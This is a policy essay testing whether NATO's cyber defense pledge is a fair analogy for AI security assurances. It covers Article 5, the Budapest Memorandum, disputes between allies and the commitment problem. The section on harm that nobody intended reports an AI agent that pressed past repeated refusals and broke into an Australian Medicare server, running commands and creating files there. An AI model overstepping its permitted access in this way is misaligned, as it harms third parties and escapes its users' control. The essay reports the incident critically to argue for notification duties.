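# Where collective cyber defense fails as an analogy for AI security assurances

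## What NATO promises in cyberspace and what an AI assurance would promise

In collective cyber defense, allied states pledge to treat a serious cyberattack on one of them as a matter for all. The best-known pledge is that of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of North American and European states. Its members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the same duty to help as an invasion.

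An AI security assurance is a promise of security that a leading AI power (the guarantor) would make to a state (the recipient) that agrees not to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It is so far only an idea, but some people who work on AI governance see it as a way to keep more states from racing to build such systems. NATO's pledge is an obvious precedent because strong states promise to help weaker ones against cyberattacks. Whether the precedent applies depends on what the allies have promised one another, which is less than many people assume.

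### Article 5 and its extension to cyberattacks

The pledge rests on Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*. The parties agree to treat an armed attack on one or more of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. If one occurs, each party must help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which can include armed force, to restore security in the area.

Article 5 commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", so each ally judges for itself what help the situation calls for. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* describes this wording as a compromise. In the late 1940s the European governments wanted a guarantee that US forces would deploy automatically if someone attacked them. The United States did not want to promise anything so specific, so the drafters settled on wording that obliges every ally to assist without fixing the type or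 degree of assistance. An ally can meet the obligation without sending soldiers. Article 11 leaves further room, because each party carries out the treaty under its own constitution, and some governments need parliamentary approval before they send forces abroad.

The treaty sets no procedure for triggering Article 5. According to NATO, the duty to assist arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and requests or consents to collective action. In practice, the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, would meet at once to discuss whether the event qualifies. The attacker need not be a state, but the attack must have some international element, so a purely domestic act of terrorism falls outside the clause. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

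NATO extended Article 5 to cyberattacks by interpretation, without amending the treaty. Its 2014 *Wales Summit Declaration* affirmed that cyber defense is part of the alliance's core task of collective defense, because a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack. The declaration left the North Atlantic Council to decide case by case when to invoke Article 5 in response to a cyberattack.

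At their 2021 Brussels summit, NATO leaders went further and recognized that the combined impact of serious hostile acts in cyberspace "might, in certain circumstances", count as an armed attack. Several intrusions could therefore qualify together even if none would alone. The change followed a series of ransomware incidents, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. According to Wiedemar's *NATO Article 5 collective defense in cyberspace*, these incidents affected nearly all critical infrastructure sectors in the United States and other member states.

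The allies have declined to remove either hedge, "might" or "in certain circumstances". When Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised fears of cyberattacks spilling over into NATO territory, a NATO official refused to speculate on how serious an attack would have to be to trigger Article 5 (Pearson and Landay, 2022). In September 2026, the alliance's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, called Article 5 "deliberately ambiguous". London Business News' *NATO chief refuses to reveal what would trigger Article 5* reports his reason, which is that a published threshold would let an adversary calculate how far it could escalate without provoking a response.

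That is a sensible reason, but the ambiguity that keeps an attacker guessing also gives a reluctant ally room to do very little. Fakty's *Намеренно неоднозначная* (2026) reports that Rutte was speaking during an argument over Slovakia's obligations. The Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, had said he did not want his country drawn into a war because of "some Article 5".

Most hostile cyber activity falls well short of triggering Article 5. In July 2025, NATO (2025) condemned Russia's malicious cyber activities and declared its solidarity with the targets. It also recognized that Estonia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had traced such activity to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Individual governments thus handled attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack, and the collective response was limited to a statement. Wiedemar finds only one malicious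 cyber campaign against a member that set off a major public discussion of Article 5, the one against Albania in 2022. The allies have never invoked the article over a cyberattack, so there is no precedent for how they would honor the cyber part of their pledge. It is also unclear how many serious attacks the pledge has deterred, because attacks that never happen leave little trace.

The allies also do less for one another from day to day than the phrase "collective defense" suggests. Under the policy they endorsed in Wales, NATO's fundamental responsibility in cyberspace is to defend its own networks, while each ally develops the means to protect its national ones. National security services hold almost all of the alliance's cyber capabilities and lend them to NATO on request. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*, NATO helps its members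 build their own cybersecurity rather than providing it for them, partly to discourage free riding. This follows from Article 3 of the treaty, under which the allies maintain their own capacity to resist attack.

The NATO precedent is a promise that allies will help once a cyberattack passes a threshold they will not disclose, and each ally chooses how much help to give. The states that receive this promise have already committed to defending themselves.

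### Positive and negative assurances

Security assurances can be positive or negative. A positive assurance is a promise to help a state if someone else attacks or threatens it, as in Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack or threaten the state oneself. Article 1 of the same treaty can serve as an example, because the parties undertake to settle their disputes peacefully and to refrain from any threat or use of force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations.

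A state that fears its neighbor wants a positive assurance, which is a promise of help from a strong friend. If it fears the strong friend, that promise does not address its fear, and it needs a negative assurance instead. Nuclear powers have given both kinds of assurance to states without nuclear weapons.

The AI proposals are called strategic benefit-sharing. Under them, the United States would trade some of what it gains from advanced AI for commitments from other states, such as joining a coalition on safe development or stopping certain kinds of high-risk work. The possible inducements include money, monitored access to American models, and a voice in how the United States evaluates and deploys its systems. Some inducements concern national security, and these include both kinds of assurance.

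Positive assurances include US protection in a regional or global conflict. In extreme cases, this could mean extending the nuclear umbrella, the threat to answer an attack on a protected state with American nuclear weapons, as the United States already does for NATO. Positive assurances also include cybersecurity assistance and other technology that favors the defender, such as better defenses against biological weapons. Negative assurances are promises of restraint. The United States could verifiably commit not to create AI systems with certain offensive capabilities, or to create a system that refuses commands that could threaten other states. It could also guarantee that it will not engage in certain surveillance or trade practices.

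This is a list of options, without a draft agreement. Its proponents also doubt that benefits alone would persuade a state to give up something as large as its own advanced AI program. They distinguish benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Examples of power-sharing include handing over the weights of a frontier model (the trained numbers that make it work) or granting a veto over key development decisions. A security assurance falls close to the line between the two. The guarantor keeps all of its own capabilities, while the recipient gets a claim on how they will be used, and the value of that claim depends on what the guarantor promises.

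Security assurances are hard to find elsewhere in the literature. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, groups the options into sharing the resources for AI development, sharing access to advanced systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. None of these is a promise to defend anyone. The paper does include security as a motive, since a leading state might share defensive AI applications, such as tools for cybersecurity or pandemic detection, to strengthen collective security. But sharing those tools is different from promising to help a state when it is attacked. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, also contains no promise to defend, as Hatz (2025) summarizes it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Its three commitments are domestic regulation of frontier AI, broad sharing of the benefits, and coordinated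 restrictions on what non-participating states can obtain.

No government appears to have offered an AI security assurance, though governments have granted and withdrawn access to AI models. According to *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*, a Slovenian news report published before NATO's 2026 summit, the US administration imposed export restrictions that temporarily barred foreign nationals from using the most capable American models, then lifted them after talks with allies. The developer Anthropic extended its cooperation to 150 organizations in 15 countries. Such access can help a state find vulnerabilities in its own networks, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help if that state is attacked. The report also doesn't mention any undertaking to stay out of frontier AI as part of these dealings.

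### The argument from NATO to AI

No AI assurance is in force, so anyone who wants to judge one has to reason from promises that do exist. The argument from NATO is that small states can rely on the alliance's pledge because it has certain features, and that an AI assurance would have the same features, so states could rely on it too. The argument depends on six features, each presented below as a premise with an explanation of how it supports reliance on NATO's pledge.

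1. The threat is external. An attack on an ally comes from outside the alliance, so the guarantor's strength counts in the recipient's favor.
2. The guarantor's promise binds it. The allies have ratified a treaty, and an ally that broke it would pay a price. This makes the pledge a credible commitment, one that others believe because breaking it would be costly or impossible.
3. The obligations are mutual. Every ally owes help to every other, so a government that lets the pledge decay weakens its own protection.
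4. A shared identity supports the obligations. In the treaty's preamble the allies appeal to a common heritage and to democracy, and in Wales they called themselves a "unique community of values". A government that feels part of such a community may help where a narrower view of its interests would counsel staying out.
5. Help does not require control of the recipient's systems. Allies run their own networks and can accept intelligence, expertise or diplomatic backing without handing those networks over.
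6. Help can arrive in time. An ally under attack can hold out while the others consult, agree and act.

If all six hold for both promises, a state could give up frontier AI and count on its guarantor much as a small ally counts on NATO.

A difference between NATO's promise and an AI assurance matters only if it removes a feature that makes NATO's promise work, and most differences do not. Article 6 of the treaty, for example, largely limits the duty to assist to the area north of the Tropic of Cancer, whereas an AI assurance might go to a state in the southern hemisphere. This difference is irrelevant because the limit determines where the promise applies and is not the reason allies trust one another. Even when a difference does remove such a feature, it may weaken the analogy only partly, or another arrangement may replace what is missing.

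Each premise makes a claim about NATO as well as one about AI, so the test applies to both, and the claim about NATO can be the weak one. The second premise is an example. Article 5 lets each ally decide for itself what help is necessary, so its text binds rather loosely, and it would be unfair to dismiss an AI assurance merely because the guarantor kept similar discretion. A critic would have to show that the AI assurance would lack what makes NATO's loosely worded pledge believable. The obvious candidates are joint exercises, the troops that allies station on one another's territory, and decades of planning together.

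Some scholars hold analogies to a lower standard than this. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, a comparison that critics often reject because the two technologies differ so much. She found that most of the value of such comparisons does not depend on close similarity. They supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. On that view, we can still learn from a NATO comparison by seeing where it fails. But Hatz also notes that transferring a policy directly from one domain to another does require close similarity, and the six-premise argument attempts such a transfer. It infers that an AI assurance would protect states because NATO's promise does, and a state deciding whether to give up frontier AI would be staking its security on that conclusion.

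A vague promise would also be worth less to the recipient of an AI assurance than it is to a NATO member. The NATO member still has its own forces and cyber defenses, whereas the recipient would have agreed to forgo the most capable AI systems of its time, quite possibly including the ones it would need to defend itself. The recipient would have good reason to ask for a commitment that spells out what the guarantor will do and when, which is what the Europeans wanted in the 1940s and did not get.

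## When the protector may itself be the threat

The argument from NATO begins with the premise that the threat is external, so a small ally can take comfort in having a strong guarantor. A state that has agreed not to develop frontier AI has more reason to be uneasy about its guarantor's strength, because the guarantor holds the systems that the state has given up. Such a recipient faces danger from three sources:

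- Another state may attack or threaten it.
- The guarantor may harm it deliberately, for example by spying on it, cutting off its access to AI or pressing it for territory.
- The guarantor's AI systems may harm it by accident, although nobody in the guarantor's government or companies wanted them to.

A positive assurance covers only attacks by other states. To guard against deliberate harm by the guarantor, the recipient needs either a negative assurance from that guarantor or a positive assurance from a different one that is strong enough to make the first hesitate.

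Neither kind of promise covers accidents. A guarantor can keep a promise never to attack while an AI system built by one of its companies breaks into the recipient's networks. To guard against this, the recipient would want the guarantor and its companies to have a duty to test AI systems, contain them, report incidents quickly and let outsiders check the work. Defense pacts such as the North Atlantic Treaty contain no such duties because they deal with what states do to one another on purpose.

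### The Budapest Memorandum

Russia gave Ukraine security assurances and later invaded it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, a large part of its nuclear arsenal remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control over its use. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and asked for security guarantees in return. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), such guarantees would have amounted to an alliance-type commitment, which none of the guarantors was willing to make. Instead, Ukraine got the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), which the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed in Budapest on December 5, 1994. The bargain resembles the one behind an AI security assurance, in which a state forgoes a powerful technology and states that keep it promise some security in return.

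Most of the Budapest Memorandum consists of negative assurances. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and to refrain from the threat or use of force against it. They also undertook not to use economic coercion to subordinate its sovereign rights to their own interests, and not to attack it with nuclear weapons unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies. In each case the three powers "reaffirm" a commitment. The word is accurate because they had already accepted much the same obligations toward other states, and the memorandum added little beyond naming Ukraine.

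The memorandum's one positive assurance is narrow. The three powers promised to seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". A conventional invasion, however large, does not meet that condition. The promised help was also only a referral to the Security Council, where Russia is a permanent member and can veto any substantive resolution, even when Russia is the aggressor. A final paragraph commits all four signatories to consult if questions arise about the commitments.

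In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a draft resolution against the referendum that Russia was using to justify the annexation, but Russia vetoed it. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum provides for. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but the Russian minister stayed away. On February 24, 2022, Russia launched its full-scale invasion, and the next day it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion.

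Russian officials argued in 2014 that the memorandum obliged Russia only to refrain from using nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text contradicts them, because the three powers promised that "none of their weapons" would ever be used against the country. But the same sentence makes an exception for self-defense, and in 2022 President Vladimir Putin claimed to be acting in self-defense. Most governments rejected the claim, but no one could enforce their judgment. An AI assurance with a similar exception would have the same weakness. A guarantor that had promised not to conduct cyber operations against the recipient could enter its networks anyway and claim it had to stop a third party from launching an attack through them.

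The Budapest Memorandum does not quite prove that security assurances are worthless, though people often cite it as proof. The United States and the United Kingdom did not attack Ukraine, and the memorandum did not oblige them to defend it, so the weapons they have supplied since 2022 go beyond what they promised in 1994. No one had given Ukraine a positive assurance that covered a conventional invasion by Russia, so we cannot learn from this case how well such an assurance would have held.

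In this case, a negative assurance from a much stronger neighbor lasted only until that neighbor changed its mind, less than twenty years later. The case also shows that a positive assurance against one of the guarantors has to work without that guarantor's consent. A drafter can solve the consent problem by having each guarantor promise to act independently. Keeping a guarantor to its negative assurance is harder, and depends on whether it can bind itself by something other than its word.

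### Conflict and espionage between NATO members

NATO members have spied on one another, come close to war, and in one case threatened to take an ally's territory. It would therefore be unfair to compare the worst conduct of a hypothetical AI guarantor with an alliance whose members never threatened one another.

In 2013 Belgacom, then Belgium's state-controlled telephone company, discovered that its network had been hacked. Documents that the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked that year pointed to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The intruders had lured Belgacom engineers to counterfeit web pages that installed spyware on their computers. Belgacom was a valuable target because it served the European Union's institutions in Brussels, and one of its subsidiaries carried calls between telephone companies around the world. Belgian prosecutors investigated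 for years, but the British government would not cooperate and nobody stood trial. The alliance did not issue a collective statement like the one it made about Russian military intelligence in 2025. American intelligence also used Danish cables to spy on politicians in other allied countries.

This was a serious intrusion by one ally into the critical infrastructure of another, and Belgium's alliance with Britain neither prevented it nor offered a remedy. Belgium still went on relying on NATO. Its government apparently judged that a partner could spy on it and still come to its defense. That was probably right, because espionage by a guarantor damages trust but doesn't make the guarantor's other promises worthless.

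Greece and Turkey came closer to war in 1974. That July, Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greek and Turkish soldiers fought each other there, though both countries had belonged to NATO since 1952. Cyprus was not a member, so the fighting did not trigger Article 5, and the alliance had no procedure for a war between two of its own members. Dissatisfied, Greece withdrew from NATO's integrated military command and did not rejoin until 1980. The United States Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978. The embargo did not get Turkish troops off the island, but it shows that a stronger ally can at least penalize one that uses force.

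In the dispute over Greenland, the threat to Denmark came from its stronger ally, the United States. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and NATO's Article 5 covers it. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out using military or economic force to acquire it. The pressure peaked a year later, when the White House described military force as an option and Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that had sent personnel to Greenland. On January 21, 2026, he ruled out force and withdrew the tariff threat after talks with NATO's Secretary General about a future agreement on the island.

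Denmark refused to negotiate over sovereignty. Its prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on another NATO country would end the alliance. Denmark also increased spending on its Arctic defenses, starting with a package of about 14.6 billion kroner (roughly $2 billion) in January 2025, and invited European allies to exercise with its forces in Greenland. In a December 2025 threat assessment, Denmark's military intelligence service observed that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies.

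Article 5 would have been difficult for Denmark to use. It covers an armed attack on a party and does not exempt attacks by other parties, so the remaining allies could have owed Denmark help. But the North Atlantic Council decides by consensus, and the United States could have blocked any collective decision, much as Russia blocked the Security Council. Denmark's real protection was that thirty other allies had reason to object, the European Union could threaten tariffs of its own, and the United States had bases and intelligence cooperation to lose. It is hard to know how much each of these mattered, or whether Trump ever meant to carry out the threat.

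These cases show that a strong ally can be a danger within NATO, as it could be under an AI assurance. The difference is one of degree, but it matters a good deal. Denmark had many other allies and its own armed forces when its guarantor turned on it. The recipient of an AI assurance might have only one guarantor, and it would have agreed to do without the most capable AI.

The difference would become one of kind if the guarantor gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls it "trampling" when the United States exploits such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. A great power can already overwhelm most small states, and it refrains mainly because of how others would likely react. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that restraint,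 because no coalition could punish the guarantor.

Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is attainable. Its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. They also focus on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, and an American government would presumably be less willing to override the interests of its friends. Even so, a government deciding whether to give up frontier AI has to plan for decades, and it cannot be sure that such an advantage will stay out of reach or that it will still count as a friend.

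### Harm that nobody intended

In June 2026 an AI agent using an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website while researching public medical spending for staff at the American company. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

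There the agent discovered that the server would run commands sent through the public part of the site without requiring a login. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The portal held aggregate figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had met repeated refusals on the way in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, that it "didn't accept no for an answer".

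The breach took place on June 18 (early morning on June 19 in eastern Australia). OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of the company's training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox for security tips. The email came 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware (*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*), and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email on September 11 and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

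OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which agents took actions their users had not intended.

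The harm in Australia was small, and the case is little guide to how bad such accidents could become. It better illustrates what a defense pact leaves out. Australia has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951, but the treaty did not help here because there was no armed attack, the American government had no part in the breach, and nobody intended it. Neither government broke a promise to the other. Australia lacked a rule requiring someone to notify it promptly, and neither a positive nor a negative assurance would have supplied one.

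Australia set about making such rules for itself. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which are the subject of Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That report states that the agent had broken no current Australian law. The planned remedies include a new regulator, deadlines for reporting incidents, and possibly a criminal offense of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News, relaying a report in The Guardian, lists six duties for AI companies that the government will consider:

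- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government of incidents quickly
- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules

A recipient of an AI assurance would want much the same list from its guarantor. But national law has limited reach. Australia can set conditions for companies that want to do business there, but a smaller market has less bargaining power, and no foreign regulator will get to inspect the guarantor's military systems. Duties between states would be more useful, and precedents exist outside defense policy. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

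There are some steps toward AI rules between states, but none is binding. On September 21, 2026, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of frontier AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more ambitious. It presents a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Unlike a security assurance, the treaty would limit the leading powers' own development.

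Reporting duties would also make a negative assurance easier to police. An intrusion by a runaway agent can look much like espionage to the server's owners, and Australia knew that this one was an accident largely because OpenAI said so. A recipient that finds an American AI system in its networks may be unable to tell whether the guarantor broke its promise or an American company made a mistake. The guarantor could therefore pass off a deliberate operation as an accident. Even if the guarantor is honest, foreign officials may not believe that the company acted without the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers viewed Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

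### The Vassal's Wager

An argument about middle powers combines these dangers. Middle powers are states such as Japan or the United Kingdom that have global influence but cannot keep pace with the United States and China in AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what these states might do if the great powers race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One option, named the "Vassal's Wager" in the paper, is to ally with one of the great powers and hope that it wins.

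The argument's premise is that access to AI capabilities will come to outweigh everything else in world politics. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best systems also improves them fastest, so its lead grows until it amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The wager succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with rivals who can see they are about to lose. Even then, its ally has no recourse against anything the patron decides to do, including violating the ally's sovereignty.

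The patron is less likely to meet all three conditions than to meet any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gives its patron a 70 percent chance of meeting each condition, provided that it has met the ones before it. The chance that the patron meets all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. If the government also sees a 70 percent chance that the patron would then respect its sovereignty, the figure falls to about 24 percent. A positive assurance does little to change these numbers. It might help the ally survive an attack by the patron's rival, but it does not stop the patron from losing control of its AI or turning on its ally.

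This argument is strong if its main assumption is right. The paper acknowledges that the future is harder to predict if AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own development, because no single factor would then decide the outcome. A low chance of success is also no reason to reject the wager unless a middle power has a better option. Refusing a patron would not protect it from a war between great powers or from an AI system that nobody controls.

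Another reply is that a leader gains from having secure partners. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson bases a plan for middle powers on the United States' need for them in its competition with China. In a fuller version published by the research organization Forethought, he suggests that they support American foreign policy, host data centers and adopt American AI widely. The American government would then have an interest in keeping them strong, and AI companies would lose customers if the government cut these countries off. He does not recommend that middle powers build frontier AI themselves, so his plan is compatible with the bargain behind an AI assurance.

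The United Arab Emirates, for example, gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure, according to Chatham House, a British research institute. It could get good terms because it had capital and energy to offer. Chatham House concludes that the country depends on American technology but is "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

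Being useful to the leader may not protect a partner for long. A partner's value depends on what the leader cannot easily get elsewhere, and advanced AI could leave fewer such things. Davidson himself imagines a future in which the United States accounts for 99 percent of the world's output, and warns that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also says that AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers. Even now, being useful does not rule out pressure. The United States demanded Greenland from Denmark, a close and loyal ally.

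Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reaches the opposite conclusion from Davidson about what middle powers should build. In an interview that Reed introduces, Leicht warns that a dominant AI power might want a weaker country's land, or a military base there, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. He thinks allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. Accepting an AI assurance would mean giving up that option.

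A state could also respond to the wager by not depending on one patron. If the United States and China each promised to protect it against the other, deliberate harm by one would trigger the other's positive assurance. Davidson doesn't propose this, but he comes close. He wants middle powers to keep China available as an alternative supplier of AI, and to be willing to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States denies them access. This would give them leverage over access to AI, and rival guarantees would extend the same logic to security.

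In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia jointly guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Germany inherited Prussia's commitment but invaded Belgium in 1914, and Britain went to war, citing the guarantee. Britain did not need Germany's permission to act, so a promise from several rivals can offer protection against one of them, which the Budapest Memorandum could not. The guarantee still did not spare Belgium four years of occupation, and historians doubt that Britain would have fought if it had not also feared German control of the continent.

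Rival AI guarantees would have similar limits. The guarantors might prefer a deal with each other to a fight over a small state, and each would worry that the other was using its protection to gain influence there. The guarantees would still not cover accidents, and the recipient might have to open its networks to two sets of foreign AI systems instead of one. Above all, the arrangement works only while each rival is strong enough to deter the other. If one gains a decisive strategic advantage, the other's guarantee will no longer protect the recipient when it most needs protection.

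## Whether a leading AI power can bind itself

The second premise of the argument from NATO is that the guarantor's promise binds it. Whether it does matters most for a negative assurance, which no rival could enforce against a guarantor with a large enough lead in AI. Even an honest guarantor can be unreliable. If everyone can see that the guarantor will one day gain from breaking its promise, the recipient has reason to doubt the promise from the start. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

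### How growing power undermines a promise

The standard account comes from research on why states go to war when a deal would leave both better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes two states that bargain repeatedly over something both want, such as territory, and that both know one of them will soon be stronger. The rising state would like to promise that its demands will stay modest, because its neighbor might otherwise attack before the balance shifts. But once it is stronger, it can demand any division the neighbor would accept rather than fight, and no court or police force can hold it to its promise. The neighbor foresees this and may choose war now, although both states would prefer an enforceable settlement.

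In this account, neither state hides anything from the other and their motives never change. The neighbor still distrusts the rising state, because greater power will give that state a reason to break its word. Even if the neighbor expects no invasion, it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the growth of Russian military power before 1914, which alarmed German and Austrian leaders. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. But Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pursued a more aggressive policy there whatever its intentions.

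Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Nobody will believe a rising state that promises to settle for less than it will be able to take by force, and this limits what it can offer. A deal fails when the rising state gains more power in a single step than the two sides save by not fighting. In a simple version of the model, war destroys a share d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the other one prefers to fight now when

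Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20 percent of the value, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percentage points. The two sides can strike a new bargain each year if one state's chance of winning rises by 5 points a year, but not if it jumps by 40 points at once.

A state that is considering an AI assurance can refuse the bargain and keep its own AI program, or join one with other states. It is unlikely to contemplate war with its guarantor. The reasoning is otherwise much the same, and it suggests that how fast the guarantor gains power matters as well as how much it gains. If AI made the United States slightly stronger each year, the parties could adjust their arrangements gradually. A sudden jump, for instance after AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI, would leave no time for that.

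### The power-shift and type-shift problems

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if AI gave it the means. The aim is to keep a frightened adversary from starting a war to stop American AI development. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles.

Today's evidence that a state will keep its promises, and its incentives to do so, may count for little once that state is far stronger. A state that behaves well while other great powers can constrain it may behave differently when they no longer can. A financial penalty that looks enormous now could seem trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger.

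The type-shift problem is that the promiser's intentions can change. A state's "type" here is how much it would want to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders may grow more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. This problem adds to the one Fearon describes, in which a rising state is unreliable even though its motives stay fixed.

Since Patell and Guest write about adversaries, we have to judge for ourselves what carries over to states that forgo frontier AI. Both obstacles do, because they arise from the guarantor's future strength and future leaders, whoever receives the promise. The level of reassurance that the other side needs is different, and for some recipients it is probably higher. In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary that has seen a signal of restraint refrains from war only if

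p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that the promiser turns aggressive, c is the adversary's cost of fighting, and V is its loss if the promiser exploits its advantage. Suppose that V is 100 and c is 40. The adversary will tolerate a risk of up to 40 percent, because war is so costly. A state with a promising AI program has a cheaper way out. If that program would keep it safe, and refusing the assurance would cost it only 5 in lost benefits, it should refuse whenever it puts the risk above 5 percent.

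The guarantor also has less reason to bind itself. The United States might accept substantial limits on its power to avoid war with a nuclear-armed adversary, but a small state poses no such danger. The restraint Patell and Guest describe covers only threats to a country's survival, while a recipient would also want protection from lesser harms. However, a friendly state starts with more trust in American intentions, and American voters may object more to breaking a promise to a friend.

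### An illustration of the guarantor's choice

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a guarantor could gain 10 today by breaking its promise to a recipient, perhaps by forcing the recipient to hand over a port. It would also lose 15, because other states would trust it less and some would retaliate. It would end up 5 worse off, so it keeps the promise.

Some years later the guarantor has a commanding lead in AI. Breaking the promise would now gain it 100, because it could dictate terms to the recipient on almost everything, and would still lose it 15. It would end up 85 better off, so it breaks the promise, even though its motives haven't changed.

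To make the promise credible again, the total penalty has to reach at least 100, which means adding 85 to the existing 15. Patell and Guest formally derive the same condition, that an aggressive state holds back only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. In practice the penalty might have to be larger, because a guarantor that sees an even chance of escaping punishment would need to face a penalty of 200 for the expected penalty to reach 100. The existing penalty of 15 may also shrink as other states lose the power to retaliate.

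The penalty for breaking the promise is harder to set when a new government may gain more from breaking it than the last one did, a change called type shift. One government might see a gain of only 10 from breaking the promise, even once it has the AI lead, while its successor sees a gain of 100. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to restrain the most aggressive government likely to take office.

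### Which signals an aggressive state can imitate

A guarantor that intends to keep its promise could try to prove it by accepting a cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of doing this, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs and reducible costs. Applied to a promise of restraint, they work as follows:

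| Signal | When the guarantor pays | Effect of keeping the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing |
| Sunk costs | At once | None, it pays either way |
| Installment costs | Later | None, it pays either way |
| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost |

A guarantor can bind itself by making a public pledge of restraint that its voters or foreign partners would punish it for breaking. An aggressive state can make the same pledge, so the pledge alone does not show whether a state is aggressive. This is harmless if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the pledge, because even an aggressive state will then keep it. If the penalty is too small, an aggressive state can make the pledge, wait until it has the lead, and then break it.

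Patell and Guest doubt that damage to its reputation would be enough to deter a state from breaking its promises. American voters might forgive a broken promise that benefited the United States, and other countries can retaliate only while the United States still needs something from them. Some penalty would probably remain, since ruling hostile countries is less attractive than outgrowing them.

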